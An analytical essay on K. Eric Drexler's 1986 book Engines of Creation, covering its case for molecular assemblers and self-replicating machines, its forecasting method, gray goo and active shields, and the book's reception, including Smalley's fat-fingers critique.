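# Drexler's Engines of Creation (1986): argument, reception and legacy

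## What kind of book is Engines of Creation, and why does it claim to see ahead?

*Engines of Creation: The Coming Era of Nanotechnology* (1986) is a book for general readers by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. It is about machines that build with single atoms and machines that think, neither of which existed when Drexler wrote. He argues that both are physically possible and will probably come, and that they could enrich humanity or destroy it.

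Anchor Press/Doubleday published the book in New York in 1986. Oxford University Press published an edition in 1990 and Fourth Estate published another in London in 1996, and Drexler wrote a new afterword in both years. His list of editions dates the Japanese translation to 1992, although he had already mentioned an edition in Japan in his 1990 afterword. A Spanish translation appeared in 1993, and Russian, Italian, French and Chinese translations appeared between 2000 and 2005. An expanded e-book marked the twentieth anniversary.

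Drexler came to the subject from spaceflight. His master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was a design for a solar sail, and he was at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory when he published the four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the book's first chapter is based on. In that paper, *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed that chemists learn to design new proteins, make molecular machines out of them, and use those machines to build tougher ones. Near the end he remarked that anyone concerned with humanity's long-range future would have to think about the opportunities and dangers, and the book is more or less an expansion of that remark.

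Drexler uses "nanotechnology" to mean technology that handles individual atoms and molecules with control and precision. He contrasts it with bulk technology, which ranges from chipping flint to etching silicon, since even a 1980s transistor held trillions of atoms. *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (Bayda, Adeel and colleagues, 2019) traces the word to the Japanese scientist Norio Taniguchi in 1974, twelve years before Drexler's book. It later came to cover almost any work at the nanometre scale.

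An assembler is a programmable molecular machine that would bond atoms, or small groups of atoms, into nearly any stable pattern. A replicator is anything that can get copies of itself made. Drexler takes the term from the zoologist Richard Dawkins and applies it to genes, ideas and self-copying assembler systems. The book's glossary distinguishes replicators that pass on changes they undergo, such as a rabbit's genes, from those that need not, such as the rabbit itself, whose offspring don't inherit a notch in its ear.

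### Minsky's foreword

Marvin Minsky, an MIT professor and a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote the foreword. He vouches that "the thinking is technically sound" and that Drexler had spent years exposing his ideas to sceptics and dreamers around MIT, and had sometimes changed his views as a result.

Minsky also warns that detailed technological forecasts beyond about fifty years are virtually impossible. He compares looking ahead to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning". If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is only about one in three. His remedy is to start from firm foundations and support each step in several different ways before adding the next, and he thinks Drexler did both.

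The acknowledgements reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition (Drexler, 2006), list Minsky among the people who read and criticised drafts. Drexler had read much of Minsky's *The Society of Mind* in manuscript and drew on it for his chapter about thinking machines. Minsky later supervised Drexler's doctorate. The foreword is therefore decent evidence that the argument had faced hard questioning at MIT, but weaker evidence about the chemistry, which was not Minsky's field.

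### Structure and style

The fifteen chapters fall into three parts. Part I, "The Foundations of Foresight" (chapters 1 to 3), describes the machines, the competitive pressures that would lead people to build them, and a method for judging claims about the future. Part II, "Profiles of the Possible" (chapters 4 to 10), takes the assembler as given and works out its uses in production, computing, space, medicine and life extension, ending with the limits that growth would still meet. Part III, "Dangers and Hopes" (chapters 11 to 15), covers weapons, defences and the institutions that might keep the technology under control.

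If assemblers cannot work, most of Part II fails, apart from some of what Drexler says about artificial intelligence, and most of the dangers that Part III would guard against disappear. The proposals for public fact-finding and linked electronic text in chapters 13 and 14 could still work without assemblers.

Drexler explains his ideas with everyday comparisons. He describes atoms as beads, says enzymes cut and paste, and compares a virus's parts coming together unaided in a test tube to getting a car by "putting automotive parts in a large box, shaking it". He likes to put objections as blunt questions and then answer them. He ends the argument of chapter 1 with six of these: whether quantum uncertainty, heat or radiation would wreck molecular machines, why evolution never made assemblers, whether life needs special magic, and why people should not simply wait and see.

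Drexler uses evolution to frame nearly everything in the book. In chapter 2 he follows variation and selection through crystals, RNA in test tubes, dog breeds, the space shuttle, factory quality control and science itself. In the RNA case, a molecule that copies itself 10 percent faster than its rivals leaves about a thousand times as many descendants after a hundred generations, which is why small advantages matter to him. Ideas evolve in the same way, as what Dawkins called memes. Drexler advises, "Ask not whether a rumor is true, ask instead how it spreads," since ideas can spread without being true.

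Engines of Creation also habitually uses the future tense to describe what assemblers and companies will do. It predicts that nanotechnology and its consequences "will sweep the world within ten to fifty years". This fits poorly with the method of chapter 3, which depends on distinguishing what could happen from what will happen.

### The method of chapter 3

Drexler asks three questions about any future technology: what is possible, what is achievable, and what is desirable. Natural law determines what is possible. What is achievable depends on present circumstances and on competition, which Drexler thinks set a lower limit as well as an upper one, because advances that improve life or add to military power will be virtually unstoppable. What is desirable depends on people's differing dreams and shared fears, but they can choose only within the limits set by the first two answers.

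He then separates projections, which are claims about what natural law allows people to build, from predictions, which are claims about when they will build it, or by what route and at what cost. Drexler has little faith in predictions. The space shuttle was clearly possible, he notes, but forecasts missed its cost by billions of dollars and its launch date by several years. He compares the problem to a race in which the finish line is known but the runners' path and pace are not. In a note to chapter 5, he explains that he describes future machines in deliberately old-fashioned settings, such as a computer with a cooling pipe bolted on top, partly because a fully up-to-date picture might sound like "a bogus prediction of what will be built".

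Drexler argues that projections are safer because engineering requires less certainty than science. A scientific theory makes exact claims about everything everywhere, so no finite set of measurements can prove it. An engineer needs to know only that one quantity is below another. A suspension bridge, for example, stands as long as the stress in its cable is below the breaking stress, and the designer doesn't need exact figures for either. Such results can hold even after the theory behind them is superseded, which is why engineers can still plan spaceflights with Newton's law of gravity. People can also know what an instrument will do without knowing what it will discover. Scientists predicted the quality of the Voyager probe's pictures of Saturn's rings when the cameras existed only as drawings, but were surprised by what the pictures showed.

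Drexler says that scientists decline to predict discoveries, and engineers design for the tools they have or expect soon. Hardly anyone therefore studies devices that are based on present science but need future tools, and Engines of Creation is about these devices.

Drexler uses Leonardo da Vinci as his test case. Some of Leonardo's machines worked once people could make the parts. Ball bearings came into use about three hundred years after he proposed them, and gears with cycloidal teeth almost two centuries after. His flying machines could never have flown as drawn. Drexler attributes the difference to what Leonardo knew. Leonardo understood the geometry and leverage behind slow machines of levers, pulleys and rollers, and lacked only hard, accurate parts. He was right that flight was possible, because birds fly, but he knew no aerodynamics and so could not calculate the forces on a wing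 or the power required.

Drexler argues that the workings of molecular machines, like those of gears, can be predicted before anyone builds them. Physicists know the laws of ordinary matter, atoms come ready-made and identical, and living cells show that molecular machinery is possible, just as birds showed that flight was.

Drexler sorts Leonardo's drawings with five centuries of hindsight, but a forecaster has to sort designs in advance. Drexler supposes that Leonardo probably had doubts about the aircraft, but gives no evidence for it. His better reply is that theories of matter have survived so much testing that the remaining rivals differ too little to matter to an engineer. That answers doubts about the laws, but engineers still have to work out what the laws imply for a large molecule. Drexler himself reports that biochemists with the best programs of the day could not predict how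 a long natural protein would fold.

The distinction between science and engineering matters for protein folding. Natural selection requires only that proteins fold reliably, not that people can easily predict how, but a designer can choose sequences that fold predictably and ignore the rest. In the 1981 paper Drexler counted about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences for a protein of 1,000 amino acids. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, about 10⁶⁰⁰ would be left to choose from. The count doesn't show how to find one. For that he relied on known techniques, such as placing charged groups and chemical cross-links where they would hold the shape. Later work supported his reasoning. By 1988 the chemist William DeGrado and colleagues had designed a protein from scratch, although the general folding problem remained unsolved. Its folded form was stable by 22 kilocalories per mole, against 4 to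 9 for natural proteins of similar size.

### Possible and reachable

A larger difficulty is that even if an object breaks no natural law, there may be no series of steps that leads to it from present tools. If such steps do exist, we can't infer their cost just from knowing that the object is physically possible.

In a note to chapter 1, Drexler acknowledges that an assembler might be unable to build some physically possible structures. He imagines one that, like a stone arch, would collapse unless all its pieces were already in place, and whose design leaves no room for scaffolding. He expects few useful structures to have this problem. But he describes a similar obstacle when explaining why evolution never produced assemblers. Life changes by small steps and cannot shut down its protein-making machinery to install something better. By his reasoning, then, natural selection can fail for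 three billion years to produce a useful machine that is physically possible.

Drexler's main reason for expecting human research to do better is that it has a particular route to follow. Cells already contain working motors, bearings and programmable builders, and biochemists can take some of these apart and watch them reassemble. Protein machines could then build a second generation from stronger materials. In 1981 he argued that doubters would have to maintain that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot consist of protein, or that protein machines cannot build tougher successors. This is a serious argument, though it moves the burden of proof onto the doubter. The step from protein machines to tougher successors is the weakest, and probably where the argument would fail if it does, because nature offers no example of it. Drexler concedes that no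 cell makes diamond fibre.

Drexler adds that each step towards assemblers brings the next within reach and pays for itself, so rival firms and armies will keep going whatever anyone prefers. That is a claim about economics and politics, and the laws of nature are no evidence for it. One expensive intermediate step with no product to sell could stall the sequence. Drexler doesn't estimate the cost of any step in chapters 1 to 3.

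Drexler mostly concedes that time and cost cannot be predicted. Engineers cannot accurately predict when a technology will arrive, he writes, because the methods that succeed depend on details that nobody foresees. In the mid-1950s physicists could tell that microcircuits were possible, but could not have foreseen the masks, etching and ion implantation that made them practical. *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of his 1991 book with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, also describes the timetable as unpredictable, because it depends on where people put their effort. The "ten to fifty years" in chapter 1 of *Engines of Creation* is therefore a prediction by the book's own definition, and it deserves no more trust than Drexler gives to predictions in general.

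### The debt to Feynman

The most famous scientist Drexler cites in support is the physicist Richard Feynman, who gave a talk called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom" to the American Physical Society in December 1959. In chapter 3, Drexler quotes Feynman as saying that the principles of physics do not rule out moving things atom by atom, that such control would allow chemical synthesis to order, and that this was "a development which I think cannot be avoided". Drexler also uses Feynman as a caution, since Feynman foresaw machine-guided synthesis but not its date or cost, and biochemists meanwhile learned to make DNA by other means. Drexler's own route starts at the molecular scale, with proteins, rather than with machines building ever smaller machines, as Feynman imagined.

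Many accounts trace nanotechnology back to Feynman. Bayda and colleagues call him the father of modern nanotechnology, and a 2021 chemistry paper, *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation*, presents Drexler's molecular machines as inspired by him. The anthropologist Chris Toumey checked this history in *Apostolic Succession* (2005) and found seven scientific citations of Feynman's talk in its first two decades, and fewer than ten in every year before 1992. He also wrote to pioneers of the scanning tunnelling microscope and related instruments, which let people see single atoms and later move them. Gerd Binnig, Heinrich Rohrer, Calvin Quate and Don Eigler all denied that Feynman had influenced their work. Eigler had read the talk years before he first moved atoms, but said it had no influence on the technical side.

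Toumey concludes that the field arose independently and adopted Feynman afterwards, largely because Drexler championed him. His evidence is limited, because citations are a crude measure of inspiration, as he half admits, and his choice of three microscopy breakthroughs as the test favoured a history centred on instruments. He did find one clear case of Drexler's 1981 paper influencing laboratory work. The protein designer Carl Pabo told him that Drexler had been a key source of his motivation. In chapter 1 of the book, Drexler cites Pabo's 1983 article in *Nature* to support the idea of designing proteins to fold predictably. A reader would take the article for independent support, though it drew partly on Drexler's own idea.

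Drexler told Toumey that he had already begun to form his ideas when he came across a mention of Feynman's talk in *Physics Today* while looking up references for the 1981 paper. Drexler and Feynman met once, at a party in Drexler's apartment that same year. Feynman's son Carl, who brought his father to the party and later read drafts of the book, could think of no scientist who entered the field because of the talk "except for Drexler", though Drexler's account casts doubt on that exception.

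## What does the book say is coming, and what does it want done?

*Engines of Creation* argues that people can eventually build assemblers, because cells show that molecular machines work. Assemblers can copy themselves, which would make goods very cheap and terrible weapons easy to produce. Thinking machines would speed all this up. The book holds that nobody can stop the race to develop these technologies, so the democracies should lead it, use their lead to build defences, and find better ways of settling technical facts before they have to rely on them.

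### From enzymes to assemblers

Drexler concludes from the machinery of living cells that "assemblers definitely are feasible". He argues that engineers can combine parts like those in cells into more complex machines, and that molecular machines can direct chemical reactions under a program, as ribosomes do when they follow RNA instructions to build proteins.

An assembler would let chemists control where a reaction happens. They can already build long chains in a chosen order, because a growing chain has only one place where the next unit can attach. But if a chemist wants to replace one particular hydrogen atom among a hundred on the surface of a rounded molecule, stirring in another chemical will seldom work, because small molecules seldom react only at the chosen site on a large one. A programmable protein machine would hold the large molecule, press the small one against the right spot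 until they bonded, and then repeat the process. An early version might build a diamond fibre by adding carbon atoms to one small spot, layer on layer. The fibre would be over fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium. Machines made of such materials could work in acid, in a vacuum or at temperatures that ruin protein.

Heat is an obvious worry because it keeps everything at this scale shaking. Drexler replies that cells cope with it. Some copy DNA with less than one error in 10¹¹ operations, using enzymes that proofread the copy, and he thinks assemblers may need something similar. At that error rate, only about one in a hundred machines of a billion atoms would contain a misplaced atom. But cells achieve this accuracy with one family of reactions and with enzymes that evolved for the job. DNA copying doesn't show whether an assembler's arm could place reactive carbon atoms on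 diamond as reliably, or remove one after a mistake, because the chemistry is different.

Drexler's reply on evolution is stronger. He argues that life could never stop making proteins for long enough to install something better. People have often outdone evolution by starting from other materials. Alloy steel is ten times stronger than bone, and copper wire carries signals a million times faster than nerves. So the lack of natural assemblers is weak evidence either way. Evidence that assemblers are possible would have to come from chemistry, and chemists later disputed whether chemistry supports the idea.

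### A copy every thousand seconds

In chapter 4 Drexler sketches an assembler of about a million atoms. It is a box with a stubby arm, a device that reads instructions from a molecular tape, and conveyors that bring in fuel and parts. A replicator would need several such arms, chemical processors and a simple mechanical computer of about 100 million atoms. The total comes to less than 150 million atoms, which he raises to a billion to be safe. If the system places a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as bacteria take under good conditions.

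If only the original replicator made copies, it would make 36 in ten hours and enough to form a speck in a century. If the copies also copy themselves, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are 2³⁶ replicators, about 68.7 billion. Together they weigh only one to two milligrams if their atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms. But their total mass passes a ton after about 66 doublings, or 18 hours, and the mass of the Earth after about 138, or 38 hours. These times match Drexler's "less than a day" and "less than two days", though he adds the condition "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

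To support his estimate of the copying speed, Drexler points out that enzymes such as carbonic anhydrase can process almost a million molecules a second, and that short limbs move faster than long ones. An assembler arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so a million movements a second would be as slow for it as one movement a minute is for a person. But an enzyme that repeats one simple reaction is a poor guide to an arm that must change tools and hit a chosen site, so a million movements a second may well be too high. The error would matter less than one might expect, because even if the arm were a thousand times slower, the replicators would outweigh the Earth in a little over four years.

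The result depends on the assumption that the doubling never stops. Every copy needs usable raw materials, a supply of energy and somewhere to put its waste heat. Someone has stocked the bottle with the right chemicals, but a replicator outside it would need extra machinery to break down rock or living tissue, and would have to compete for sunlight or fuel. The arithmetic gives good reason to think that a well-supplied vat could produce tons of assemblers overnight, but it doesn't show that they could consume a planet.

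### A rocket engine grown in a vat

Drexler needs huge numbers of assemblers because each one builds so slowly. He imagines a flat sheet of them laying down a solid block, with each arm covering a patch 100 atoms wide. The sheet would take about an hour to build a layer as thick as a piece of paper and over a year to build a slab a metre thick. Faster arms would help, but if they finished the slab in a day, the waste heat from each square metre could cook hundreds of steaks. He therefore suggests making small blocks and stacking them, or having assemblers work throughout the object's interior at once.

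The rocket engine, the book's main example of abundance, is built by the second method. An operator lowers a base plate into a steel vat and floods it with a milky fluid full of assemblers, which have multiplied in another vat and then received new instructions. A "seed", a tiny computer that holds the plans, sits on the plate. Assemblers stick to the seed, get their position from it and catch others where the plan calls for more, until they form a scaffold in the shape of the engine. Pumps then replace the milky fluid with a clear one that carries fuel and dissolved raw materials. Some assemblers let go and wash away, leaving channels for the rest to work in. Those that remain build diamond fibre where the engine needs strength and sapphire where it must resist heat and corrosion, then withdraw. In less than a day the vat holds a gem-like engine with less than a tenth of the mass of a metal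 one.

The finished engine contains no nanomachinery, and Drexler calls it fundamentally quite conventional, but the assemblers that build it in the vat are less so. With the right design, he writes, an assembler system that makes engines would differ from one that copies itself only in its programming. The book's promises and its warnings are therefore about the same machines.

Chapters 6 to 9 apply nanotechnology to space and the human body. Light, cheap spacecraft would give people access to the materials and energy of the solar system. Cell repair machines would enter tissues and correct damaged molecules, which could cure disease and reverse ageing. For people who would die before such machines exist, Drexler discusses biostasis, which means preserving the body, especially the brain's structure, until later medicine can repair it. The best-known form is cryonics, which uses extreme cold.

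### Thinking machines and design-ahead

In chapter 5 Drexler distinguishes two kinds of artificial intelligence. Social AI deals with human minds and leads towards machines that could pass for a person in conversation, while technical AI deals with the physical world and leads towards automated engineering. He expects technical AI to matter more to the technology race, and thinks it may also be easier, because a machine that passes for human has to imitate human knowledge and habits as well as think. He writes that some AI systems will show few traits of an educated person and will serve only as "powerful engines of design". His leading example is EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had designed winning fleets for a war game and could revise its own rules of thumb.

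Drexler takes it as settled that minds can come from mindless matter, since evolution produced them through variation and selection. An automated engineer could work in much the same way by generating designs, testing them in simulation and keeping the good ones. It wouldn't need to be conscious or sociable.

Drexler bases his argument about speed on hardware. Nerve impulses travel more slowly than sound, and brain cells signal each other with chemicals that drift across a gap at junctions called synapses. He expects assemblers to build computers smaller than a synapse and a million times faster. A machine that could think like an engineer, but a million times faster, would do a year's work in about half a minute. Faster hardware wouldn't give a program the ability to do engineering, so the argument depends on someone first writing software that can, which assemblers don't supply.

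Drexler expects AI and assemblers to speed up each other's development, because better design software brings assemblers closer and assemblers build better computers to run the software. He also expects design-ahead, in which companies and governments use simulated molecules to design products for assemblers before any assembler exists. He thinks competition makes this almost certain. A stock of finished designs may therefore be ready when the first assembler works, and "years of quiet design progress may well erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness". Simulations would have to be good enough for many designs to work when first built. Drexler hopes wide safety margins and alternative designs will make this possible.

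### Gray goo, and what worried Drexler more

The gray goo passage takes up only a few short paragraphs of chapter 11. Drexler imagines artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s, outcompeting real ones and "crowding the biosphere with an inedible foliage". He also imagines tough artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere in days. He explains that the replicators need not be gray or gooey, and he uses the name to stress that they could outcompete living things and still be worth less than crabgrass. He concludes that humanity must never let certain kinds of accident happen.

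Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) traces the fear of runaway self-copying machines to the 1910s and credits Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular ones.

A few pages later Drexler says that containing simple replicators "seems no great challenge". They would have no intelligence, and nobody would have designed them to escape. Engineers could limit how many times the replicators copy themselves, or make them depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. They could also store several copies of the instructions in each replicator so that it corrects mutations or shuts down. Most computer programs fail when changed at random, so replicators run by ordinary programs would be unlikely to evolve. He considers theft and deliberate abuse a greater problem, because they involve intelligent opponents.

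Drexler fears states more than any other opponent. Governments could use replicators and AI to conquer territory, spy on people and control them. Even brutal states have needed workers, and mass murder has been hard to organise. Advanced technology would make workers unnecessary and genocide easy, so Drexler thinks a totalitarian state might kill its population. He concludes that no oppressive state can be allowed to take the lead. He moves too quickly from a state not needing its people to killing them, since rulers may want subjects for other reasons, but he is right that a government that doesn't depend on its people has less reason to treat them well.

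### Who should lead

In chapter 12 Drexler considers ways to stop the research and finds problems with each. A researcher who refuses to take part leaves the work to others. A local or national ban works only where the public has power over its government, so even a successful one would give the lead to a more repressive state. He finds a verifiable worldwide ban more promising, but sees two obstacles. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, military or commercial value, so there is no obvious place to draw the line. Inspectors also can't be sure of finding a microscopic replicator or a piece of software, as they can a reactor. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying nuclear-armed countries and then trusting the conqueror.

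Drexler thinks racing ahead in secret is no better, because the Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could. He doesn't expect a balance of power to hold either. In the past a country could fall several years behind and remain safe, but with fast replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

Drexler wants the democracies, which he says led the world in software and biotechnology, to keep a lead large enough to let them be careful. He says they should work as openly as they can, avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory, and offer the Soviet Union a part in the project. He wants activists to press for delaying only the most dangerous work and give up on stopping the whole field.

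### Limited assemblers, sealed laboratories and active shields

The leading group would need ways to share the benefits without spreading the danger. Limited assemblers would make only what their builders programmed them to make, such as houses or toothbrushes, and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. People could then have most of the wealth nanotechnology offers. This would weaken both the moral case for releasing unrestricted assemblers and the incentive to steal them.

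Scientists and engineers would still want assemblers they could program freely. Drexler proposes a sealed assembler laboratory for them, a gray object the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. At its centre is a work space no wider than a human hair, with room for millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors, a shell of explosive-like metal and oxidizer, and a thick diamond sphere surround it. Any attempt to break in sets off the charge and destroys the contents. Only information can leave the laboratory, so users could test even voracious replicators inside.

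That is a large exception, because someone could perfect a dangerous replicator in a sealed laboratory and keep the design until an unrestricted assembler became available elsewhere. The laboratories would also speed up work on attacks as well as defences. Drexler therefore relies on the laboratories only to buy time, and permanent safety has to come from active shields.

An active shield is an automated defence built "to protect without threatening". Drexler compares defence against replicators to an immune system, but his clearest example is a set of satellites that fire only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launches them. No general could order them to attack a city or blockade space. Other countries could inspect the designs, the components and the production steps to confirm this. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, still discusses the idea under the name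 "multipolar active shields" in *Defend Against Physical Threats*.

Shields, and the AI systems that would help design them, have to be trustworthy, and Drexler relies heavily on redundancy to make them so. In his example, a bridge that needs five cables soon falls if it has one spare, but with ten spares it should outlast the Earth many times over. The online edition notes that a reader found a problem with the arithmetic. The calculation also works only if the cables fail independently, and he admits that a dozen parts with the same design flaw are no safer than one. For AI he therefore wants many systems of different designs that check and balance one another, each with parts that reject unethical actions, like a conscience. He says little about how engineers would confirm that such a part worked.

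### Finding the facts

Leaders would have to judge whether a particular replicator or shield was safe, and Drexler thinks existing institutions do this badly. Expert committees meet in secret, opponents fight in the press, and scientific journals are slow and give little attention to questions that matter only for policy. Chapter 13 proposes the fact forum, based on physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz's idea of a "science court". Kantrowitz had argued for reaching the Moon with several smaller rockets, but he lost to supporters of one giant rocket and felt they had never answered his argument.

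In a fact forum, each side lists what it considers the key facts in order of importance. The two sides then argue and cross-examine each other, starting from the top of each list, while a referee looks for statements that both accept. A panel of experts from neighbouring fields, whom either side can reject for bias, then writes opinions on the remaining disputes and identifies what is still unknown, but makes no policy recommendations. Kantrowitz tried a version at Berkeley on health hazards at Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State. The two opposing scientists and a panel of graduate students agreed on eleven statements of fact. This is encouraging, but it was only one trial, and it concerned an existing site where measurements had been taken, whereas a forum on active shields would have to judge machines that didn't exist yet.

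Chapter 14 describes hypertext publishing, an idea Drexler takes from Theodor Nelson and the Xanadu group. Anyone could publish in a shared electronic library, link any passage to any other and earn royalties from readers. Links would work in both directions, so a reader of a bad argument would see the refutation attached to it, which on paper would be a separate article the reader might never find. Drexler thinks the greatest benefit would be that readers could newly notice what is missing. If critics can easily attach objections, an important claim with no good objections attached has probably survived a real test.

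That works if competent critics have looked and readers see what they wrote. Drexler would let readers filter out the "utter garbage" that open publishing would bring by setting their screens to show only sources they trust. But readers could use the same setting to hide their critics.

### The weakest link

The chemistry may fail at the step from protein machines to tougher ones. If that step works, the plan for survival is weakest in the period between the first assembler and the first working shield. Drexler writes that dangerous replicators will be far simpler to design than systems that can stop them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The leader must therefore stay ahead long enough to build a shield before anyone else builds a dangerous replicator. Drexler doesn't estimate how long that would take.

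It is also unclear why rivals would wait. If a lag of one day could be fatal, as Drexler says, a government that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack early, even if the leading country is unthreatening. Yet he expects that opponents will "presumably see no advantage in attacking" if the democracies are strong and unthreatening. In a paper for the Foresight Institute, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that relying on unilateral "peace through strength" puts the world on a course towards war, and that assemblers would ultimately require an integrated international security system. He conceded that this would take unprecedented cooperation and restraint.

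The problem with the shields is that they would have to recognise and destroy dangerous machines all over the world while leaving everything else alone. The novelist John Robert Marlow, in Nanotechnology Now's *The Superswarm Option* (2004), called the concept "seemingly suicidal", though he admitted that he had struggled to think of an alternative. Drexler defends the shields on the grounds that nobody had suggested a plausible alternative. That is a reason to study them, but not evidence that they would work, and engineers could test them only in simulations and in spaces the width of a hair before relying on them to protect the biosphere.

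## How was the book received, and what did its author later revise?

Most of the first reviewers accepted the idea of molecular machines but doubted the timetable, the politics or the optimism. Two weeks before publication, a reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1986) asked whether the book was science fiction or cockeyed optimism and answered, "A lot, yes, along with some blurry thoughts and misquotes." The reviewer credited Drexler with answering critics and describing the dangers, and expected some readers to call the whole idea preposterous, adding, "No doubt some of it is, but some of it may not be."

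Terence Monmaney reviewed the book in The New York Times on 10 August 1986, under the headline "Nanomachines to Our Rescue". Monmaney replied to the prediction that nanotechnology would sweep the world within ten to fifty years: "That would be nice, but it is ..." Monmaney added that computers and the Moon landings were splendid but hadn't made any utopian dreams come true. This is a reason to doubt that nanotechnology would bring about a utopia, not that assemblers could be built.

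Nanotechnology Now's *Engines of Creation K. Eric Drexler* reprints part of that review along with two written for librarians. In Choice, A. J. Read found the case plausible and easy to read, but complained that 40 pages of notes were useless because the text had no references to them. Kurt Baumgartner, who worked for a chemical company, wrote in Library Journal that nanotechnology "will indeed become a reality" and that Drexler kept straying from it into philosophy, politics and defence.

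The warmest review came from the science fiction writer G. Harry Stine, in Reason's *From Alchemy to Androids*. Stine called the book seminal and was, if anything, more confident than Drexler, writing that people already could, or soon would, arrange atoms in any pattern. He also wrongly described the assembler as a protein that takes its instructions from "its DNA chains"; proteins don't contain DNA. Drexler most feared an oppressive state but still expected democratic governments to lead the work. Stine thought the biggest danger to the technology's development was control by government bureaucracies or endless study by academics.

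Richard Slaughter, who writes on futures studies, wrote the most searching of these reviews. He thought it would be wrong to dismiss the book as fantasy, because Drexler knew the science and didn't hide the dangers. But he objected that Drexler treated the technology as inevitable, invited readers only to guide it, and relied on an outdated picture of world politics. The objection about inevitability is a little unfair, since Drexler does argue in chapter 12 that a ban would be very hard to enforce. The objection about world politics has held up well, because Drexler allowed up to fifty years for the technology but planned around rivalry with the Soviet Union, which collapsed five years after the book was published.

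None of these objections concerned the chemistry. Omni, a popular magazine of science and science fiction, ran an article on nanotechnology in November 1986, and Drexler credits it with popularizing the term "gray goo".

### The Foresight Institute

When *Engines of Creation* came out in 1986, Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to promote the book's ideas and prepare for their consequences. Slaughter thought these two aims conflicted, because an organisation that argues for a technology is badly placed to ask whether anyone needs it.

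The institute held its first research conference in October 1989. According to the Foresight Institute's *1989*, 150 invited participants came from three continents, and an earthquake ten days earlier had forced the organisers to move the sessions from Stanford to a hotel in Palo Alto. Tracy Handel of DuPont and John Foster of IBM presented laboratory results, Handel on a protein designed from scratch and Foster on imaging atoms and pinning single molecules to a surface. Drexler presented only a design, for an assembler that would position molecules with a standard deviation of less than 0.04 nanometres, about a quarter of the length of a carbon-carbon bond.

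The conferences attracted more scientists over the next decade, but few of them took up the idea of the assembler. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes the November 1998 meeting, which had about 300 attendees, a Nobel laureate as keynote speaker and a forum sponsored by the National Science Foundation. In his lunchtime speech, Drexler attacked his critics and insisted that "there is no controversy". The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told the magazine that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise in building small structures grew. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, said that Drexler's books had "had a tremendous effect on the field" but that Drexler was now "almost a bystander".

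Links with cryonics did further damage. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, was a director of both Foresight and the cryonics organisation Alcor, and Drexler sat on Alcor's scientific advisory board. In the same lunchtime speech, Drexler called it a "national disgrace" that US health policy didn't include cryonics. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) was already referring to "The Cult of Nanotechnology".

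### A label for other work

Many researchers already studied thin coatings, small particles and ever smaller transistors. In the anniversary edition's opening letter, Drexler recalls that interest in their work multiplied when they called it "nanotechnology". He eventually gave up the word and renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

The US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes it as coordinating federal research rather than handing out grants. By Drexler's account, the initiative's founders took care to "invite not one speaker, spend not one dime" on molecular manufacturing, and the subject was taboo in the United States for a decade. He thinks they feared the public would expect miracles from them or blame them for monsters, and found it simplest to call the idea nonsense.

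Other writers at the time told a similar story. The New Atlantis (2004) held that members of Congress thought they were paying for Drexler's vision, not for "stain-free nano-pants". *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a blog post, argued that officials had rejected assemblers for convenience, since nobody had carefully studied which side had the better science. But these writers sympathised with Drexler, and there were other possible motives. Whitesides and others had scientific doubts before the programme existed, and a funding body could reasonably prefer work that researchers could already do in a laboratory.

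Fear of runaway machines peaked in the same years. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had asked at the 1989 conference what people could do with a trillion processors. In April 2000 Wired published his "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a long, gloomy essay about what such technologies might do. In a paper for the Foresight Institute, Robert Freitas treated the gray goo scenario as a technical problem and proposed calling it "global ecophagy", the eating of the Earth's living matter.

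In Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and infect people, according to University of Toronto Magazine. Drexler had thought such evolution unlikely. In July 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged self-replicating machines too far off to concern regulators.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his case against assemblers in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001). In its subtitle, the question of how soon the robots Drexler imagined will arrive is followed by "The simple answer is never." Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, so a machine would have to control all of them. The fat fingers problem was that the machine's fingers would themselves be made of atoms, and too few fingers would fit around a reaction site a nanometre across. The sticky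 fingers problem was that atoms would cling to the machine's hand, which often couldn't release them in the right place. An interviewee in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* had already used both phrases in 1997, and called the assembler community "a fan club".

Drexler and seven colleagues replied in 2001 that many reactions involve only two partners, so a machine can fix one to a surface and bring the other to it with a single tool. They also argued that the problems can't be fundamental, because ribosomes make proteins in cells without having either one.

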